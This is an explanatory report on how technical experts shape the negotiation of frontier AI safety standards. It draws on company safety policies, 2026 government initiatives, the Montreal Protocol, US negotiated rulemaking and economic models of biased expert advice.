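# The role of technical experts in negotiating standards for frontier AI

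## Frontier AI standards and the experts who negotiate them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build. A frontier AI standard is a written rule or test method that other parties expect the developers of these models to follow, whether it is voluntary or backed by law. Technical experts draft most of the wording. They work for developers, government institutes, testing organisations and universities, and they take part in negotiations because few other people know how these systems work or how to measure what they can do. "Technical expert" here covers anyone who takes part because of that knowledge, regardless of employer.

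In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage uses "standard" in a broad sense to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems. He compares such standards to the limits on contaminants in food and the tests that an aircraft has to pass. In the stricter sense, a technical standard is a document that a recognised standards body has codified. Brundage points out that either can exist without the other, since some matters are hard to word precisely and some codified standards are behind a paywall, so hardly anyone reads them. He also distinguishes standards from the incentives to follow them (fines, insurance premiums, procurement rules) and from the evidence that a company does follow them. A government can therefore announce a standard without having a penalty for breaking it or a way to detect violations.

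### Company policies, laws and what lies between

Developers wrote rules for themselves before governments had much to offer. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are measured levels at which a rule requires action, such as stronger security once a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve provide for their own revision. The main difference from a standard is that the company that wrote the policy can rewrite it alone, and several have changed theirs since METR's count.

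A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it, but it may still let them decide the substance of what it requires. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must define thresholds for catastrophic risk, but in the passage METR quotes, the developer chooses them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but the developer still sets the levels. Even where a legislature has acted, someone with technical knowledge must still set each threshold, and for now that person usually works for the company that the threshold will constrain.

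A standard, as the term is used here, falls between a company policy and a law. Several parties have agreed on its text, so no single developer can amend it, but it need not be enforceable in court. The boundaries are loose, since a law may refer to a standard and a standard may adopt company practice. The Code, for example, uses tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", as company policies had done since 2023.

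### One clause and its six parts

A hypothetical clause could require a model that succeeds in more than 5% of runs on a named cyber test to have specified safeguards before release. This short clause contains six separate decisions. It is also more exact than most of what companies have published. METR found that only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

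- The harm chosen. The clause is about cyberattacks. Most company policies cover these, along with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but beyond that the lists diverge. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, and the one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR surveyed, had neither.
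- The threat model, which is a stated account of who or what could cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. The clause never mentions one, although whoever designed the test must have had one in mind, since a lone beginner and a state's hacking unit need very different help. Policies on biological weapons show how far the answers can differ. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices with a basic relevant background, and it measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. The higher of Anthropic's two thresholds concerns state programmes with moderate resources.
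- The test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* as procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. The person or organisation that tests a model's capabilities or safeguards is an evaluator. Evaluators choose the tasks and the tools that the model may use, and they decide how hard to work at drawing out its full ability. Seven of the twelve company policies address that last point.
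- The threshold, here 5%.
- The margin for error, meaning how many runs the evaluator performs and how the rule treats a result close to the line. The clause is silent on this as well.
- The consequence: specified safeguards, before release. It could have been a report to the government or a halt to training. OpenAI's policy uses two levels, so that a model at "High" needs safeguards before deployment while a model at "Critical" needs them during development too.

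The margin for error is the easiest of the six to overlook, but it can determine whether the clause applies to a model. Suppose the evaluator runs the test 100 times and the runs are independent. A model whose true success rate is 8% will still succeed five times or fewer in about 18% of such trials, and will then be exempt. With 1,000 runs, the chance that it is exempted falls below one in a thousand. The drafters could also keep the 5% threshold but exempt a model only when the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate is below that. With 100 runs, that version exempts a model with at most one success, while the plain wording exempts a model with up to five.

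At first glance, the test and the margin for error seem to be technical decisions for experts, because they depend on good measurement. The harm and the consequence seem political, because they settle what a society wants protection from and what burden it will place on companies to get it. The threat model and the threshold are harder to classify. A threat model depends on facts about attackers, but also on a choice of which attackers to worry about. A threshold is expressed as a measurement, but it also limits how much risk is allowed.

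Even that first sorting into technical and policy questions is shaky. Choosing the number of runs is partly a policy decision, because more runs give more certainty but take more money and time. The policy of acting "before release" also depends on a factual belief that the danger begins when the public gets the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, now doubts that belief. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks that emerge during development.

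### Who takes part, and in what role

Developers, regulators, government institutes, outside evaluators, academics and civil society groups all take part in these negotiations, and how much each contributes varies with the stage of the work. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on how to respond to AI incidents. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society attended, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST planned a narrower task group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Members of that group then gave feedback on the practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.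 The practices are voluntary and addressed to frontier developers.

The categories also overlap because people move between them. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100, recruited from AI safety organisations, academia, and firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the relevant experience is in those firms, so government experts have often worked in industry.

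It is more useful to ask what an expert is doing at a given moment than where the expert comes from. A witness reports facts, such as that the model succeeded in seven runs out of 100. An adviser makes recommendations, such as setting the threshold at 5%. A negotiator commits a party to a text, for example by agreeing that the company will accept 5%, provided the safeguards apply only to public release. Listeners have different grounds for trusting each of them. They can ask a witness for the data and an adviser for reasons, but they need to know that a negotiator has the authority to make the promise.

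The same expert may report a technical finding, give a personal opinion and state an employer's position in one meeting, and it is hard to tell which is which. Suppose a developer's head of safety says that a 5% threshold "isn't workable". She may mean that the test is too noisy to separate 5% from 3%, that she thinks the safeguards would cost more than they are worth, or that her employer will not sign. When a standard is voluntary, the third meaning is always a possibility, because a text that the main developers reject has little effect.

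Around the start of December 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, two heads of AI companies who are both scientists by training. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should be doing. The first question treated them as witnesses and the second as advisers. The government also asked their companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards, a request that only someone with the authority to bind a company can answer.

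Public bodies combine roles too. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI tests models before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers and contributes to emerging international standards. It also briefed Burnham by letter on the growing risks. Its findings, advice and draft texts therefore come from one organisation. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to compel them.

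### Where governments stood in December 2026

The most developed text is the European Union's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting developers and others. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and breaches of the Act can lead to fines. Formal standards take longer to develop. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international bodies ISO and IEC write them through committees of national delegates. The AI Act treats the Code as a stopgap until European standards for frontier models exist.

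In the United States the arrangements are voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text and wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead, Fortune (2026) reported. By July officials were negotiating with the companies over benchmarks, timelines and who may have access to new models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes an industry-funded standards body that Hassabis proposed the same month.

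At the end of September, the companies signed the White House Accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The White House was also considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the Accord. CNA reported that the task force first met on 15 October with a term of 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027.

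On 3 December the task force and the signatories agreed on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have a board committee review their compliance. None of these milestones specifies a test or a threshold, so the Accord has so far arranged for people to check compliance without settling most of what they will check.

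On 12 October Britain's AISI set out a programme to develop technical best practice with developers and other governments' institutes. The programme does not seek to mandate requirements, though its results could later inform formal standards. Burnham wants to use the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that they will provide it. When 22 leaders called in September for common standards and a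 possible new institution under the UN, the United States, China and Britain were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it will legislate duties for frontier AI companies, including security controls, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents. The plan also includes a new regulator and "significant penalties". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists what remains undecided: which companies the law will cover, whether the test will be based on computing power, capability or revenue, what an independent evaluation involves, and what makes a risk serious. Parliament will need technical advice on nearly all of these questions.

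Government experts also meet without their ministers. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to a network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, as AISI reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Britain and Canada have since agreed to collaborate on interoperable security standards, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer published the terms in *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

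In all of these places, people with technical knowledge are writing, or will soon have to write, clauses like the invented one. Does having them lead the negotiation improve the standard, or does it skew the standard towards what they happen to know, believe or want? And can the parties settle the facts separately from their values? For example, could a government and a developer who disagree about how much cyber risk to accept still agree on whether a model succeeds in 4% or 8% of runs?

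## The argument for letting experts negotiate

Ministers or their officials could hear evidence from experts and then write the standard themselves. The argument for giving experts a say in the final wording has five premises. Developers and evaluators hold most of the knowledge that a good standard needs. They can't put all of it into a briefing. The technology changes faster than a legislature can act. Experts from opposed sides share methods, so they can agree where the people who sent them cannot. And parties comply with rules that they helped to write.

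The premises about knowledge and speed would justify relying heavily on expert advice, but someone else could still do the bargaining. The case for letting experts negotiate depends more on the claims about shared methods and keeping rules, which are also the claims researchers have tested most directly.

### What the developers know

Some of the best evidence that companies hold the relevant knowledge comes from efforts to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays, could deplete the layer. Five years later the Rand Corporation, a US research institute, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could cut its CFC use. Both surveyed and interviewed the industry. Rand concluded that the largest possible cut at any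 price was 25%, while the Academy's committee concluded it was 50%. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, advocates of deeper cuts could not show that such cuts were feasible, because they lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the companies. Under the treaty that followed, countries reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in 15 years.

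The episode supports the premise but also shows the danger of relying on industry experts. Both studies consulted people with the relevant knowledge, and both reached conclusions close to what the industry was already claiming. A company has little reason to lend its best engineers to people who plan to restrict it. If the regulated firms hold most of the knowledge, rule-makers need those firms' experts but also have reason to doubt them.

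How much of the knowledge is held by developers depends partly on public spending. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes suit this work because they are public bodies with in-house technical expertise. A government that hires its own evaluators relies less on what developers tell it, although AISI still needs the developers' permission to test their models.

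The ozone case also gives some support to the claim that experts cannot write down all of their knowledge. The 1979 studies collected engineers' answers to questions. A decade later, engineers from different companies worked through specific uses of the chemicals together and often found that cuts could go further and faster than anyone had believed. Some of what they reported was unknown to anyone before they started. But by then the companies faced binding cuts and had a reason to be forthcoming, so the difference probably came partly from a greater willingness to share.

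A simpler objection is that a standard is a written document, so anything an evaluator cannot put into words cannot go into it. That knowledge can still help her judge whether a clause will work. An evaluator who has run a cyber test many times may know that a tenth of the failures come from a broken tool and tell the drafters not to count those runs against the 5%. She has to see the draft to notice the problem, so a single briefing at the start would not be enough. But she does not need a vote on the draft to do this. The argument for giving her one needs another basis, such as the formal result that delegating a decision can work better than asking for advice when the expert's interests are close enough to the decision-maker's.

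### Speed

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for their Oxford study, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). They chose people with different stakes. Some write standards at the traditional bodies, some work for competing organisations, and others adopt standards in government or business. Their case study was fairness in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and they say they did not design it to represent every issue. The study's evidence on procedure probably applies to frontier safety better than its evidence on fairness does, since the same committees would follow the same rules.

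Those procedures are slow. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write. ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, although a committee can start earlier. If drafters chose a test at the start of a three-year process and kept it until the usual revision, it would be eight years old. Roberts and Ziosi consider even the faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, too slow for AI. They also warn that the lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture easier.

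ISO's delays are good evidence against leaving frontier AI standards to ISO, but they do little to support leaving them to experts, because experts write ISO standards too. The delays come largely from seeking consensus among many parties. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had almost settled. A small group could work faster, whether its members were engineers or civil servants.

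Smaller groups also favour those with the resources to attend. One interviewee contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some of the insiders' advantage therefore comes from knowing how committees work rather than from knowing about AI. Some companies place experts on several national committees, which matters because each country has one vote. Others, including OpenAI, were largely absent and did their governance work in more agile bodies.

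A legislature can also keep up by scheduling its own reviews. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, required member countries to reassess their controls beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that, according to a United Nations synthesis of the treaty's assessments. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, tells new delegates that the panels supply information to help the countries decide. Four years would be far too long for frontier AI, but a parliament could schedule reviews every six months.

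### Agreement between experts from opposed sides

The usual theory behind the claim about shared methods is that of "epistemic communities". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal International Organization, defines one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. The members share four things:

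- values, which give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would affect it;
- criteria for deciding whether a claim is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they apply to the problem in the belief that people will be better off.

Haas attributes the influence of expert communities to uncertainty. Governments facing a problem they don't understand, such as a threat to the ozone layer, ask specialists to interpret it. The specialists' account shapes what each government believes its interests are. If members of the community then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of how those institutions work, and governments that have listened to the same community are more likely to coordinate.

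The theory gives the premise less support than it first seems to. Shared methods are only one of the four items on the list, and shared values are listed first. A developer's engineer and an evaluator from a campaign group may use the same statistics and agree that a model succeeds in 8% of runs, yet disagree about whether 8% is tolerable. In Haas's terms, they are not an epistemic community. He also holds that the international distribution of power strongly limits how far states follow such networks. One study in the same issue, John Ikenberry's on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Cross (2013) points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research still concerned groups of scientists and examined single cases. Such studies can show how a community gained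 influence but not how often others failed to.

The Montreal Protocol's technology panel is a better test, because its members had conflicting commercial interests. It began work in late 1988, after governments had agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and formed separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams, aerosols and other uses. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals, and they judged whether each substitute would work in a given application. The organisers at first excluded experts from the companies that made CFCs, because those companies' long record of obstruction had made the negotiators distrustful. They admitted these experts in 1990. The panel's findings were nearly always unanimous or close to it, and its estimates of feasible cuts usually proved accurate or a little cautious. Critics called the panel too timid about as often as they called it too bold.

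Issues in Science and Technology attributes this to a few conditions. User companies had to find replacements anyway, and the panel gave them free access to more expertise than even the largest had in-house. The problems were narrow enough for a working group to solve. The members also had overlapping knowledge and conflicting interests, so they could catch one another's exaggerations. Makers of substitutes wanted a quick transition, a rushed one would hurt users, and advocates of one substitute had reason to question the claims made for another. Competition continued as the market grew. C2ES (2015), a US climate policy organisation, notes that a few chemical companies at first controlled the patents on making HFCs, a family of substitutes, but that others later developed their own processes and unpatented alternatives added price competition. The target also helped, because governments can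 count tonnes of a chemical and engineers can test a solvent.

The method failed when these conditions were missing. When participants thought they could block further controls, the panel attracted few serious experts and its reports were technically weak. When a finding would mean large gains or losses for particular firms, their experts withheld information. The treaty later had to address individual interests directly in the case of methyl bromide, a pesticide used mainly on strawberries and tomatoes, because growers could seek exemptions from the phase-out. According to a UNEP Ozone Secretariat paper on the committee that assessed these requests, any member with a financial or professional interest in the outcome of a request must stay out of all discussion of it. This rule protects the committee's independence but excludes some of the people who know most about the crop.

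The main reason to doubt that the panel proves the premise is its timing. Engineers also shared methods in 1979, but their views diverged widely. By 1988 governments had agreed on a cut, so the experts were extending a political agreement rather than reaching one where governments could not. The panel also may not deserve all the credit for what came next. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives had made policy easier well before the treaty, and *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes the general assumption that science drives policymaking.

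Frontier AI meets some of the conditions. Rival developers know enough to challenge one another's claims about what a safeguard costs or whether it works. But where a standard is voluntary, as in the United States, a company that expects a bad result can hope to block it, and the ozone panel's work suffered when companies had that hope. A finding that one company's model has crossed a threshold also hurts that company specifically, which gives its experts a reason to hold information back. The panel's method therefore suits questions such as whether a filter stops a given kind of attack, but is much less suited to deciding how many successful attacks are too many.

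### Keeping rules that one helped to write

Members of the ozone panel went back to their industries and urged others to adopt the alternatives, which is some evidence that people support work they contributed to. US regulators tried the idea on a larger scale. In 1982 the lawyer Philip Harter proposed that federal agencies negotiate regulations with the parties affected. FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* calls him the principal architect of the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, which Congress passed in 1990.

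Under this procedure, an agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff before it proposes a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes how the members weigh their priorities and make trade-offs. Consensus requires everyone to concur, unless the committee unanimously agrees to a weaker standard. The agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal, and the public can then comment as usual. Harter expected the process to take less time and money, and supporters also predicted fewer lawsuits, since the likely plaintiffs would have agreed to the text. The committees represent interests, and many members are not technical experts, so the record is better evidence about drafting together than about the value of expertise.

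In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) checked both predictions against every negotiated rule that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. There were 35, or 0.07% of all final rules since 1983. The average time from an agency's announcement that it intended to negotiate to the publication of the final rule was 835 days, and the median was 651. Rules for drawbridges over the Chicago River took 179 days, while an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule protecting farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528.

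Coglianese used the EPA for comparison, which had negotiated more rules than any other agency. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found that four of the EPA's negotiated rules took, on average, eleven months less than its substantial rules overall. Coglianese added the negotiated rules that their study had left out.

| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
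| All substantial rules in Kerwin and Furlong's study | 1,108 | 872 |
| The four negotiated rules in that study | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| Those 12 plus three still pending, if finished at the end of 1996 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

Most of the time saved by negotiation disappears when all 12 rules are counted, and the rest disappears when the pending rules are added. Coglianese's method also favored negotiation. Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, and their figure for the same four rules was more than four months longer than his. The agency's own review found that managers spent far more time on a negotiated rule than on an ordinary one.

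Coglianese's findings on lawsuits were worse for the procedure's supporters. Six of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. A White House review had credited negotiation with reducing the share of EPA rules that ended up in court from 80% to 20%. The American Petroleum Institute and Texaco challenged one of the six, a rule on cleaner petrol, within ten days of publication, although the oil industry had representatives on the committee. A news report had called that agreement "nearly litigation-proof". In another case, outside the 12, environmental groups and the owners of a power station negotiated limits on pollution near the Grand Canyon. Irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity but had not taken part in the negotiation then challenged the rule.

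Twelve rules is a small sample. Even if it is treated as random, six challenges are compatible with an underlying challenge rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The figures are stronger evidence against a dramatic improvement than they are evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits.

Harter called the findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He objected that official notices make negotiation look slow, because some agencies had published proposals long before they began to negotiate. Coglianese answered that he had started counting only when the agency announced a negotiation, which seems to answer the objection. Harter also noted that new legislation had delayed one EPA rule, on leaks from chemical equipment. Coglianese agreed but replied that new laws delay ordinary rules as well. Without that rule, the average for the other 11 falls to 940 days. If those rules also had about 130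 days of hidden preparation, like the four in the earlier study, the saving over ordinary rules is about five weeks. The two men were still arguing in 2001, when Coglianese published *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*.

Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein defended negotiation on other grounds in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000). They drew on interviews with participants in EPA rulemakings and found that those who had negotiated reported learning more and being more satisfied with the process and the rule than those who had not. This is a real benefit that would not show up in a count of days and lawsuits. But the evidence is self-reported, and a rule that satisfies companies is not necessarily stricter or better for people who took no part in the negotiation.

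Neither side tested the premise that companies comply more faithfully with negotiated rules. Coglianese mentions better compliance as a possible benefit that is hard to measure. For frontier AI, it is the benefit that matters most, because a developer that dislikes a voluntary standard can stop following it without having to sue.

### Who would write the parts about values

The Oxford interviewees also worried that members of standards bodies must present their disagreements as technical ones. That works for the dimensions of a shipping container, but it is harder with fairness. Under a US rule of thumb, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If 50% of men and 41% of women pass a screening, the ratio is 82% and the process satisfies the rule. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be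 illegal to deploy in Britain. An ISO/IEC report avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without directly addressing fairness.

Roberts and Ziosi consider replacing the traditional standards bodies, as happened with internet standards, or speeding them up, but they prefer to divide the work. ISO and its peers would write higher-level standards for management and procedure on well-established, "trailing-edge" issues. Government AI institutes and industry consortia would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, such as methods for testing models. These organisations would act as regulatory intermediaries, filling in the details of general rules for the companies that have to follow them.

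The proposal is convincing on speed, because institutes and consortia already produce such documents faster than ISO can. But it mostly moves the problem of value judgments to those organisations instead of solving it. For the invented cyber clause, an ISO standard might require developers to test for dangerous abilities and apply safeguards above a set level, while a specification would contain the tasks, the number of runs and quite possibly the 5% limit. An organisation that works more closely with AI companies than ISO does could end up setting that limit on risk for everyone else. Roberts and Ziosi suggest grants, training and early public drafts to widen participation, but they aim these reforms at the traditional standards bodies.

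*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* comes close to admitting the difficulty. It rates a group of institutes from like-minded countries high on expertise and responsiveness but low on legitimacy. It then gives safety thresholds as an example of the standards such a group should set, arguing that they reflect its members' values and appetite for risk. This has some merit because countries with similar values will find it easier to agree on a threshold, and each government can answer to its own voters for the result. But the argument holds only if ministers choose the level of risk themselves and do not merely approve a figure from their institute.

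The Montreal Protocol kept political and technical decisions separate by having governments set the size of the cut in CFCs and engineers work out how to achieve it. A parliament could try the same with AI by specifying the harm, the acceptable risk and the consequence for exceeding it. But unlike a 50% cut in CFCs, which a minister and an engineer understand the same way, an acceptable risk of a major cyberattack has no agreed equivalent in test scores, so the experts who translate that risk into a score would still be making part of the political decision.

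## How experts filter what negotiators learn

Experts who translate an acceptable level of risk into a test score also control much of what other negotiators learn about that risk. Filtering means selecting, delaying, simplifying or omitting information before it reaches the people who decide. Some filtering is unavoidable, because no minister can read the log of every test run. It does harm when the people who decide don't know what is missing or why.

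Suppose a developer's head of safety knows that a model succeeds in 8% of runs on a cyber test, and the draft standard requires safeguards above 5%. She could call the model's ability "moderate" because precision would cost her employer money, which is strategic coarsening. She could present three tests on which the model did badly and omit this one, which is selective disclosure. She could also hand over everything, with the 8% on page 640 of an appendix, and count on nobody finding it, which is overload. Filtering can also happen without intent, for example if a confidentiality agreement bound her, if the organisers never invited her, or if nobody had run the test. Asking her sharper questions would not help in those cases.

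### Why a biased expert stays vague

The standard economic model of coarsening comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender advises a receiver, whose action then affects them both, but the two want slightly different things. The sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call the advice "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

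A numerical example shows how much of the expert's information reaches the regulator. Suppose the right threshold for a standard lies between 0, the strictest value anyone finds plausible, and 1, the loosest. The expert knows the right value, while the regulator thinks all values are equally likely. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the threshold it sets and the right one, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The expert's loss is also a squared distance, but measured from the threshold she prefers, which is looser than the right one by an amount b. Without advice, the regulator's best choice is 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

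Now let b be 0.1. If the regulator believed exact figures, the expert would report 0.6 whenever the right threshold was 0.5. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the expert would add 0.2, and exact figures would soon carry no information. A vague report can stay informative because the expert can exaggerate only by a large jump, which may overshoot even the threshold she wants.

Suppose she can say only "below c" or "above c". The regulator responds with the middle of the range, which is c/2 for the lower one and (1 + c)/2 for the upper one. For the cut-off to hold, the expert must be indifferent between those two thresholds when the right value is exactly c. Her own ideal, c + b, must then lie halfway between them:

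c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

If the expert wants a threshold 0.1 above the right value (b = 0.1), the cut-off is 0.3. The regulator sets the threshold at 0.15 if she reports that the right value is below the cut-off, and at 0.65 if she reports that it is above. If the right value is 0.25, she wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "below 0.3". The regulator's expected loss falls from 0.083 without her advice to about 0.031 with it. With b = 0.25, the formula puts the cut-off at 0, which leaves no lower range to report. Nothing she says is credible, and the loss stays at 0.083.

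The ranges are also uneven. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), derives the general rule that each range is 4b wider than the one below it. An expert who wants looser thresholds is therefore most precise when the right threshold is strict. Listeners can believe her then because she is speaking against her own interest.

Further conversation between the expert and the regulator helps only slightly. Wolitzky describes a scheme for b = 0.1 in which the expert first says whether the right threshold is above or below 0.2. If she says "above", a public lottery gives her a five-in-nine chance to say whether it is also above 0.4. The risk of not getting a second chance makes her more candid at the start. The regulator's expected loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and in this case even the best neutral mediator could not lower it further by relaying messages. Most of the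 loss comes from the conflict of interest, so a better-run meeting would remove little of it.

The model assumes that the regulator knows the expert's bias, and a mistake about it can greatly increase the regulator's loss. Suppose the regulator believes that b is 0.1 when it is really 0.25. The expert now says "above 0.3" whenever the right value exceeds 0.15, and the regulator takes her at her word. The regulator's expected loss is then about 0.057, which is still lower than with no advice but almost double the loss it anticipates. For frontier AI, a regulator might infer a company's bias from what a safeguard would cost the company, but the company also knows that cost better than the regulator does.

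### When handing over the decision works better

When biased advice loses this much information, the regulator may do better to let the expert decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. In the example, an expert with b = 0.1 always sets the threshold 0.1 too loose, so the regulator's loss is b squared, or 0.01. This is about a third of its loss from relying on her advice. The regulator accepts a small, constant error, but the decision uses everything the expert knows.

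The regulator can do even better by fixing a limit in advance. Wolitzky gives the best limit for this case as 1 − b, so with b = 0.1 the expert may choose any threshold up to 0.9. The table compares the three arrangements using the formulas above. The loss with no advice is 0.0833 throughout.

| How much looser the expert wants the threshold (b) | Ranges she can credibly report | Loss if the regulator listens | Loss if the expert decides | Loss if she decides, up to 1 − b |
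|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

In this example, the regulator does better by handing the whole decision to the expert than by listening to her advice, as long as b is below about 0.29. At b = 0.25, the regulator gains from letting her decide, even though it should ignore her advice if it makes the decision itself. If the regulator limits what she can decide, delegation still helps at b = 0.3.

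Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes decision-makers worse off unless their conflict of interest with the expert is extreme. This is probably because an expert who needs approval has to consider how her proposal will look, and so goes back to slanting it. A parliament that wants to delegate would then do better to state beforehand how loose the threshold may be than to reserve the right to reject the experts' proposal.

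This is the best formal argument for giving experts more than an advisory role, but it depends on how the expert is biased. The expert in the model wants a threshold that varies with the facts but is slightly higher than they justify. An evaluator at a government institute may fit that description, and so may many scientists at developers. But a company that wants the loosest threshold it can get, whatever the facts, would choose the loosest one allowed every time if it made the decision, so its knowledge would have no effect on the result.

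### Adding experts and adding questions

Negotiators usually hear from several experts, but adding an expert may not help them learn more. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) model two experts who both know the truth and speak one after the other, each hearing what the other says. In one example, both want a higher value than the decision-maker does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. Consulting only the milder expert leaves the decision-maker with a loss of 0.0083, while consulting only the more biased one leaves a loss of 0.0332. If neither expert knew about the other, the decision-maker could combine their reports and reduce the loss below both figures. When they do know about each other, the more biased expert adds nothing, and the decision-maker does best by consulting only the milder one.

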